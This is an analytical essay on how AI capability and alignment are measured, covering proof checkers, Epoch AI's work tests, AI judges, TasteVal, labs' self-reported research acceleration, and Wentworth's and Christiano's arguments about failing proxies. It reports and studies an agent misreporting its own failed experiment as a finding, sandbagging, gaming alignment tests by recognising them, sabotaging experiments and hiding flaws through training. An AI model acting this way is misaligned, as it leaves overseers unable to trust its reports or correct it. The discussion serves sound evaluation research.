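Proofs of open problems come closest to meeting all five conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, Linford (2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can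 check. At that point OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof.

To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem, and every definition it depends on, in a formal language. The proof is a long chain of inferences, each of which must follow one of a small number of fixed rules. A short program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model proposed the step.

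Checking a proof still takes little computing as solvers improve, because the checker doesn't need to be able to find the proof. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 10 possible moves at each. A blind search might have to try 10²⁰ combinations, while checking the finished proof takes 20 steps. A better solver needs fewer tries, but the kernel's job doesn't change. If the solver improves enough to find proofs ten times as long, the same kernel can check them with roughly ten times as much computing. A human referee would have to understand the Yang–Mills manuscript, and reading it once at five pages a day would take about 230 working days.

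Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. If one of its definitions is too weak, Lean's kernel will accept a valid proof of an easier theorem. Someone could also slip in an extra assumption, but this is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Checking the definitions is hard in a subject like quantum field theory, which is a good reason to appoint a committee. But it takes far less work than checking the proof, and the work doesn't grow with the proof's length. OpenAI chose its own committee, but this matters less than it would elsewhere because outsiders with the Lean files can rerun the check.

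Writing a proof in Lean used to be the laborious part of checking it by machine, and AI is making it easier. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the achievement was translating it into a form a computer could check. In most fields, evaluation takes more effort as models improve, as it did for METR's human-timed tasks. But better models can reduce that effort in mathematics, because the Lean kernel checks their translations as strictly as any other proof.

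The kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, though, so it doesn't distinguish a proof with one small, repairable gap from nonsense, or a beautiful proof from an unreadable one.

A list of solved problems is also a poor scale, because the problems have no common unit of difficulty. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the proof came by the third day of the run. Nobody can say how many such conjectures equal one Yang–Mills proof. Neither the eighteen years the conjecture stood open nor the three days of the run measures how hard it was, since a problem can stay open for decades because few people work on it, and the length of a run depends on how much computing the developer uses.

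Such a list also leaves out the failures. If one laboratory tries 10 problems and solves 2, while another tries 200 and solves 5, the second has the longer list but a success rate of 2.5% against 20%. Laboratories could fix this by publishing the problems they plan to try before they start, although one laboratory's problems might still be harder than another's. It would also be hard to separate the system's contribution from people's, because the kernel can show whether a theorem is true, but not how much of the credit belongs to the model. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof also said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on.

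### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can, so people have to spend time measuring how well AI does it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, letting AI agents try them, and judging the results by hand. It proposed this partly because benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same bottlenecks. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried the method on his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

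Epoch AI expanded the idea in October to 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's work by the share of a checklist it satisfies. The checklist contains what Epoch AI would expect from an employee, so staff could hand a task over to a model that scored 100%. The paper reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and that staff would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

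A score of 65% may leave a person with more than 35% of the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone using the report would first have to notice the mistake, which could take longer than running the experiment properly.

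Epoch AI tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

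The table compares the two measures. The October index scores come from Mantell and Stewart. The index score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Capabilities index | Score on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

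Between the two rounds, OpenAI's model gained several points on the index but none on the work tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight points on the index and 17 on the tasks. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the index did not reflect a large difference in how useful the two upgrades were for this kind of work.

A single number can do this whenever models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split an earlier version of the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI's tasks depend heavily on judgement and presentation, which are harder to grade automatically and so probably count for little in the index.

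The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks. Suppose the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the standard error of the average difference would be about 9 points, so the gap would be slightly under two standard errors. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), another test of professional work, reversed the order. It used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although that model did badly at software engineering. Epoch AI's result therefore shows that two models with nearly the same index score can differ a lot in how well they do one organisation's work, but not that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

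Epoch AI needed its staff to do the grading because they could tell the models' output from better human work. Hong found that the models preferred their own output even when the human work was better. A model grader with that preference would have hidden much of the models' remaining gap to the employee standard, and running it more often would not have helped.

The October round also includes a case of saturation that needs little interpretation, because the test was the job itself and reaching the top meant that the model could do it. Hong, Burnham and Bye dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

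### Why alignment is harder to measure

These examples all measure capability. Some alignment researchers argue that capability meets the five conditions much more often than alignment does, and that better test design won't remove the difference.

They argue that a system has to be quite smart to do well on hard mathematics or coding problems that someone can verify. Cheating a good verifier also takes skill, so even a score obtained by cheating partly reflects ability. But a system can pass an alignment test by knowing what the testers want without caring about it, and greater capability makes the wanted answer easier to work out.

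A short calculation shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose an honest system always passes an honesty test and a dishonest one passes with probability k. If evaluators start out thinking the two are equally likely, then after a pass

probability that the system is honest = 1/(1 + k)

For a system that rarely works out what the testers want, with a k of 0.1, a pass raises the probability from 50% to 91%. For one that nearly always does, with a k of 0.9, a pass raises it only to about 53%, so the evaluators learn almost nothing from the test. This problem arises in practice when models recognise a test and behave differently. With a proof checker, k is the chance that an invalid proof gets through. It stays close to zero however well the system understands what the checker requires, because a system can know what counts as a proof without being able to produce one.

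The researchers also point out that some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose training has given a model the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. When the model applies this rule in real work, its results will contradict each other or a program will fail, which gives it a reason to find the error. Suppose instead that training meant to make a model kind has also made it want people to depend on it. Acting on that desire causes no such failure, and if the model notices the desire, whether it tries to change depends on what it already values. Mistakes in reasoning therefore tend to leave evidence for an evaluator to find, but a flaw in a system's values may not.

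The claim about cheating depends heavily on the word "good". A model that remembered the fixes for SWE-bench Verified scored higher without needing any skill at repairing code. Cheating can also demonstrate a different skill from the one being tested. A system that found a bug in Lean's kernel would show impressive hacking ability, but its score would be counted as evidence of mathematical ability.

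Another problem with drawing the line between capability and alignment is that tests for dangerous capabilities share the weakness of alignment tests. Success at a difficult task is strong evidence that a system can do it, but failure is weak evidence that it can't, since the tools may have been poor or the system may not have been trying. Developers who test for dangerous capabilities hope for a low score, and a system that knows this could perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Alignment tests can also give strong evidence, since one clear lie in a transcript is good evidence that a system will sometimes lie. In both kinds of test, it is easier to show that a system can or will do something than that it can't or won't, and most of what people want to know about alignment is what a system won't do.

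Capability is usually easier to measure than alignment, but there are many exceptions. We can check file records to find out whether an agent deleted something it was instructed to keep, which is a question about alignment. Whether a research proposal shows good taste is a question about capability, but there is no record that would settle it.

### Claims that are unsafe to test by outcome

Testing some alignment claims directly would be disastrous if the claims were false. The note for the AI Security Institute's team calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and compares them with drug development. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing the drug in a dish harms nobody, but the result may not predict what happens in a person.

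Capability research has fairly safe options along this range. A research idea is hard to judge on its own, but a good one should eventually improve benchmark scores. Likewise, a company that can't grade a document about its workplace culture can still look at profits, though by the formula for n, it would probably need a great many documents. The note argues that measuring the results isn't the dangerous step in automating capability research, but it doesn't claim that the automation is safe.

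The most direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligent system, see whether it causes a catastrophe, and adjust it if it does, but after a catastrophe nobody could use the result. Safe substitutes can also mislead, because a system that developers reward for research that looks good to human evaluators may learn to produce research that only looks good.

How much this matters depends partly on how well findings about today's models apply to much stronger ones. A commenter on the note is reassured that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Small steps help if researchers can check their conclusions after each one. Without those checks, errors add up. If a safety finding has a 95% chance of still holding after each new generation of models, it has about a 60% chance of still holding after ten.

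The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In an essay on automating alignment research, from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that much of this research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Researchers can check some of it with experiments and some with formal proofs. For example, they could train a model to have a secret goal and see whether a detection method finds it. They would already know the right answer, the result would come quickly, and a failure would harm nobody. However, a goal planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

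Carlsmith distinguishes this empirical work from conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about the argument. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so a panel might pick the better of two conceptual papers only slightly more often than chance. When the author is human, evaluators can also use what they know about how the work was produced. They usually have reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they may not have reason to believe this of an AI system.

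Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical research first, then using it to improve ways of evaluating the rest. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods, how training generalises and ways to detect deception. Companies also have a commercial motive to solve many of these evaluation problems, since the same problems slow capability research and other sciences. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may do less harm and the solutions could arrive too late.

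This is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment research can't be measured at all. But the note's main difficulty remains, because an experiment on a weaker system can't directly confirm a claim about a stronger one, and the people who judge whether the evidence carries over also rely on a proxy. Carlsmith's argument also starts with AI systems that aren't working against their evaluators. A system that was working against them could sabotage the experiments or hold back its best work, and the checks would then have to catch deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes.

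## Whether AI systems can find new measures on their own

Carlsmith's proposal relies on AI systems helping people to evaluate research better. This includes finding new measures, which a system can treat as an optimisation problem. It generates many candidate measures, scores each against a reference that people already trust, such as expert ratings, and keeps the one that agrees best. Language models can write thousands of candidates, so the reference limits the search.

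### How the reference limits the search

Suppose a system generates 1,000 worthless candidates, whose values have no relation to quality, and compares each with 50 expert labels. The correlation between a worthless candidate and n labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.14 here. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. By luck alone, then, the winner's correlation with the labels will be about

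3.24/√50 = 0.46

With 5,000 labels it would be only about 0.05.

Too few labels also make it hard to spot a good candidate. If one more candidate had a true correlation of 0.3 with quality, it would show a higher correlation than every worthless candidate only about one time in seven with 50 labels, but practically always with 5,000.

The number of labels needed grows slowly with the size of the search. The best of a thousand worthless candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.86 above it, so 2.25 times as many labels are enough to offset this thousandfold increase in the search. But extra labels only reduce the role of luck and don't correct the experts' biases. If the experts prefer long answers, the search will favour a measure that rewards length, and 5,000 labels will only make it do so more reliably. Testing the winner on fresh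 labels would expose a lucky candidate, but not this bias if the same experts wrote the new labels.

### What developers have automated

AI systems have already taken over parts of this search. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered a new rule for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. People normally write these rules by hand, including what the learner should predict, such as how much reward it will collect later. Oh and colleagues let a neural network determine some of these predictions without defining what they should mean. They trained many agents on Atari video games with the current version of the rule and adjusted the network to raise the agents' scores. The finished rule beat the hand-written ones on Atari and several leading ones on games not used in the search.

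In a sense the network found new measures, because nobody had specified what was worth predicting. But game scores determined which predictions it kept. Agents could also play as often as the computing budget allowed, so this search had far more feedback than one that relies on expert labels.

Tests written by AI need a reliable source of correct answers. In *AutoBencher* (2024), Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues had a language model propose topics and write questions, and searched for topics on which existing models did badly. They could use the models' error rates to choose topics, but not to check the answer key. They therefore gave the model writing the questions material that the test-takers lacked, such as Wikipedia articles. Without it, a search for low scores would also select questions with wrong answers in the key.

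The AI grader is the most widely used of these tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines one as a model that takes a piece of work and some context and returns a verdict. Developers adopted AI graders after finding that their verdicts agreed well enough with people's on many open-ended tasks. Developers now use them to compare models, provide rewards in training and filter training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that models trained specifically for grading often do better than larger general ones, though this training requires examples of good grading.

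Human ratings are the outside check on most AI graders, but there may be very few of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI graders on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of these, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so for most of the set, agreement with the labels meant that one model agreed with another. The paper acknowledges this weakness. All its agents and graders also came from a single family of models. If the grader and the labelling model share a bias, the agreement figures won't reveal it.

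### The limit on AI judges

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how many human labels an AI judge can save. In their setting, every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a verdict on each. The evaluator can get as many verdicts as needed, but has true labels for only a small random sample. The evaluator wants an estimate of the model's success rate that is correct on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

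Relying on the judge alone can give badly wrong rankings. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The best model will then get the lowest score, because each extra right answer differs from the judge's. Large errors are possible even when the judge is usually right. If an evaluator knows only that a judge's verdicts are correct 85% of the time, the evaluator's estimate of a model's success rate could be 15 points too high or too low. Two models' estimated rates would then have to differ by more than 30 points for the evaluator to be sure which model is better.

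The remedy is to measure the judge's bias on the labelled sample. The evaluator takes the judge's average verdict on the large set and adds the average difference between the true labels and the verdicts on the small one. With the best weighting of verdicts and labels, the labelled sample is worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better under these conditions.

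They then assume that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers. This assumption fits a new model that is better than its judge, on a task that is about as hard to judge as to do. Under this assumption, the factor cannot exceed two.

An example shows why. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are correct on 900 of the answers. A judge that approved everything would do as well. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, so its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right ones. It then rejects 200 answers, half of them right, and the 800 it approves are all right. The variance of an answer's score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 before the evaluator sees the verdict, and on average 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 afterwards. The ratio is 1.8, so 100 true labels with unlimited verdicts are as useful as 180 true labels alone.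 In this best case, the factor is always twice the model's success rate, so it can approach two but not exceed it.

Actual savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the savings factor went above two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

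The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the model, reaching a factor of 20 if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes. AI judges can therefore save a lot of labour on weaker models, and on tasks where checking is much easier than doing. For the strongest models on other tasks, an evaluator who would need 2,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 1,000 with one. If labels get more expensive as tasks get harder, a single doubling of their price would cancel that saving.

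An evaluator needs fewer labels if they know something about the judge's mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it passes 80% of a new model's answers. The model's true success rate is then 80%. But if the new model's mistakes are more convincing, so that the judge passes 40% of them, the true rate is about 73%. Error rates measured on older models can therefore make the estimate wrong when the new model makes different mistakes, which is also a weakness of judging transcripts.

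### Reed's argument about isolated research

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies the same concern to AI research as a whole. Many forecasters expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will quickly improve themselves into a superintelligence that surpasses people in every field. Reed thinks that a system working mostly inside a data centre would mainly improve its benchmark scores. The argument has three premises:

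1. AI systems become good at what they practise.
2. Developers lack the data for practising most valuable tasks.
3. They cannot simulate the missing data.

Reed concludes that AI will gain abilities in other fields as fast as companies use it and share the results with its developers. Reed does expect superintelligence eventually, so the claim is about how fast and where abilities will appear.

#### Practice and transfer

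Reed supports the first premise by pointing out that AI abilities are uneven. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lost at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says each environment takes an engineer a week and is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. If training on one task reliably improved many others, developers would not need so many of these fixes.

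Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can sum up most benchmark scores in one number. This suggests that skills transfer, but it is weak evidence against Reed, because developers train each new model on more of everything, which would raise the scores together even without transfer.

DeepMind's discovered rule is a better counterexample. The researchers carried over a way of learning to new games, so skill at particular Atari games did not have to transfer. Automated researchers might likewise improve how models learn, and the models could then pick up new skills quickly once people used them. Reed anticipates this objection and asks how the automated researchers would know which learning method was better without a varied set of real problems. Oh and colleagues' results give some support to Reed's point, since the rule worked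 better when they discovered it on a wider range of games. But games were enough to find a method that worked on other games, so the problems need not all come from the real world. It's much less clear that games would be enough to find a method that works in a law firm.

#### Data and sample efficiency

The second premise is about the data developers have. Reed argues that most text describes a task without recording how anyone did it, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. For example, Claude writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

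Optimists reply that models could learn far more from each example. Reed doubts that the industry has a good record on this, and adds that even a huge improvement is useless if there are no relevant examples. That is true before deployment, but efficiency makes a big difference afterwards. If a skill takes 10,000 real attempts to learn and customers provide 1,000 a year, learning it takes ten years. A system that is a hundred times more efficient would need only 100 attempts, which would take about five weeks. The system would still have to be deployed to learn the skill, as Reed argues, but it could learn much faster than Reed expects.

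#### Simulation

Reed gives two reasons for the third premise. One is that a system without ground truth can't tell whether it is improving. Reed's example is a model that tries to judge from the results of a "Become-POTUS" test whether its successor would be better at becoming president. Reed also infers from METR's study of SWE-bench patches that scores can rise without more patches being good enough to merge, but METR found no clear evidence that the gap between the two was growing.

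The other reason, which Reed presents as more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Markets reveal what people want through millions of choices. Until people make those choices, the information doesn't exist, so no simulator, however intelligent, can supply it.

This is convincing for elections and new products, but not for many other fields. AlphaZero, a program that Reed mentions in the chess comparison, could learn chess by playing against itself, with no human games, because the rules determine who wins. In mathematics, a proof checker gives a reliable signal without input from outside the data centre. Where no formal check exists, people still have to look for mistakes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the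 proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Much of science lies in between. To find out whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, a developer needs patients and years of trials but doesn't need thousands of businesses to adopt its chatbot. An AI company could pay for its own laboratory. Reed's argument shows that a system needs contact with whatever determines success in a field, which may require much less than deployment across the economy. The argument also applies most strongly to a system cut off from the world, but today's developers sell access to their models and can learn from how people use them.

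### What a model does when the score is hidden

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can do research without a ready-made measure. It gives them eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. A script grades the final result on hidden test data.

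Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding model, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency by this measure has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Even with an objective grader, whether progress is speeding up depends on which of these one measures.

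In the normal version, the model has access to its score on a validation set that closely resembles the hidden test. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a "messy" version that withheld the validation set, its scores and the scoring rule. They told the model only that a hidden score existed, so it had to infer from the task description what that score might reward. The table gives each model's efficiency relative to the experts.

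| Model | Score visible | Score hidden | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |

In almost every run of the messy version, both models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often assembled its set from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Current models can therefore invent a measure without being asked, and the newer one seems better at judging what makes a measure useful.

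With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, so the halving is a rough estimate. The comparison with people is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Someone should give experts the messy version too. Jaffe and Sherburn could tell that Opus 4.5's tests were poor by comparing them with the hidden score. A model or company working on a new problem would have no such score.

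The best human researchers began by repeating the same run to see how much the result varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A system that searches for measures without knowing how much results vary by chance can easily choose one that did well only by luck, as the search with 50 labels does.

A model could also reduce the amount of measurement needed by predicting an experiment's result before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 past experiments. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one in the same run gave a scaled error of 0.61, and random variation alone accounted for at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors, so their predictions are useful for choosing which experiments to run but can't replace running them.

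These tasks are cleaner than most AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are quick to grade, and did not test whether models can decide which problems are worth solving. An AI system classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the result may be due to the tasks as much as the models.

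### How AI companies grade their own research

AI developers also measure how much of their own research AI does. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how well agents did the tasks researchers gave them. The Rundown AI reports that, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

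These are real tasks, which is an advantage over a benchmark, but nobody keeps the set of tasks constant. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for writing complex code that serves models. If a fifth of all tasks were checks and the rest were this kind of coding, the overall success rate would be 36%. If half were checks, it would be 52%, even though the agents would be no better at either job.

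The grading is another source of uncertainty. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the method used for an earlier set of figures. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, they may not represent all the delegated work. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of those. The success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The omitted tasks may well be the ones that call for the most judgement, since it is harder to tell whether those succeeded.

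OpenAI's other evidence is mixed. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But researchers complained about the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

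Anthropic's estimate depends more directly on its own model's opinion. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people, and some of the ratings come from Claude. Epoch AI's study of its own work found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which is a reason to suspect that Claude's ratings are biased. A rater equally generous in both months would not produce such a large increase, but a change in the rater might produce part of it. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

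METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled. METR studied the company for eleven weeks and based its estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than on Claude's opinion of its own work. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

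When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Reed would expect automated research to improve scores on such tasks too, so the acceleration can't show whether automated research also improves the abilities that these benchmarks leave out.

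## The objection that the final check is also a proxy

Developers can check one measure against a second, and the second against a third, but eventually somebody has to look at the results and decide whether the system is good enough. They might read some transcripts, go through complaints and look for anything odd. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this last check is a proxy too, and a poor one where alignment is concerned. His argument comes from the LessWrong discussion about whether capabilities will generalise further than alignment. It has six steps:

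1. Developers steer an AI system with a feedback signal, such as human approval. The signal is a proxy and fails under enough optimisation pressure.
2. Developers plan to notice each failure, improve the signal and carry on.
3. To notice a failure, they need some way of telling that something has gone wrong.
4. Whatever they use for this governs the outer loop, the cycle in which people inspect results and change the system or its measures. Over many rounds, the loop favours systems that pass this check.
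5. The check is also a proxy, because people often can't tell when or where a problem occurred, even in hindsight.
6. More rounds therefore won't remove the problems that the check misses. Aligning a strong optimiser takes something more than feedback.

Wentworth does not present this as a proof that alignment is impossible. Steps 3 and 4 are hard to deny, since nobody can fix a problem on purpose without some sign of it. Step 5 is a claim about how good people are at spotting problems, so its strength depends on how much they miss.

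Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Reviewers can see 80 of them, and each round of fixes removes 90% of the visible ones. Eight visible flaws remain after the first round and, on average, fewer than one after the second. All 20 hidden flaws are still there, so the number of visible flaws has fallen by 99% but the total has fallen by only 79%. A third round would remove less than one more flaw on average, while a new inspection method that exposed half of the hidden flaws would reveal ten more to fix.

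The loop has still done a lot of good here. Whether the other 20 flaws matter depends on what they are. Twenty awkward habits of phrasing would be harmless, but a single tendency to mislead people when the stakes are high could do more harm than all the flaws the reviewers removed.

The result is worse if some fixes only hide a flaw. Suppose one in ten of the flaws that disappear from view remains in a less noticeable form. The reviewers see the same improvement, but after two rounds the system has about 28 hidden flaws instead of 20.

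### Christiano's account of failing proxies

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a similar failure on the scale of a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He first distinguishes goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. A campaign can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It can't rely on trial and error to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning lets people try a huge number of strategies, so it helps much more with goals that they can measure quickly.

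People will use proxies for the second kind. Christiano expects them to cope for a while by recognising failures, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. As the world gets more complex, working out how to improve the proxies becomes too hard for people, so they have to use trial and error for that too. Trial and error needs a score, so people keep the improvements that do best on some other easily measured goal.

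In one of Christiano's examples, a government rewards its police for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security, and may end up with suppressed complaints and a false sense of security. It could respond with surveys of victims and surprise inspections. Suppose it then has so many automated systems to supervise that it lets software choose the measures, and the software keeps whichever ones lead to the highest public satisfaction a year later. Public satisfaction has become the final check, and hiding police failures would raise it.

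Christiano's account predicts that the outer loop will work at first, so developers' success at replacing failed benchmarks is not evidence against it. But the prediction is hard to test because "for a while" doesn't specify a date. Christiano also thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for some time, and countries that slowed down would fall behind.

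In the comments on the essay, Christiano adds that his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes how failure would look, not what he most expects. Carl Shulman replies that such a gradual decline would be unstable. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as click-maximising social media. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

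Christiano also thinks developers could probably stop their systems from killing people, for instance by having the systems take actions that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because by then the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand.

### Why people miss problems

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth gives more detailed reasons to expect that people will miss problems. Engineers in most fields build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that humanity probably survives if this works for alignment, and that researchers should therefore concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Two of these cases, a sudden jump in capability and a system that deceives its developers, are well known, but most of the essay is about more ordinary ones.

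Training can hide problems. If a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, they may stop the software from reporting errors. Customers then have as many problems as before, but the executive no longer sees them. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this method, people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to earn higher ratings. This fixes some problems, but it also favours whatever mistakes the raters overlook. The model doesn't have to be clever or dishonest for this to happen, because training selects for whatever earns higher ratings.

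Wentworth calls the method "uniquely terrible" for this reason. That seems too strong, because training against any imperfect detector can make the remaining problems harder to see, whether the detector is a person, a test or another model. Wentworth also worries more generally about organisations that train a system until they no longer see any problems. One objection is that companies hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that disasters eventually expose some of these problems, and that twentieth-century technology made it hard for a disaster to kill everyone.

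People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works perfectly, so testing it doesn't prompt them to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and they publish the plans.

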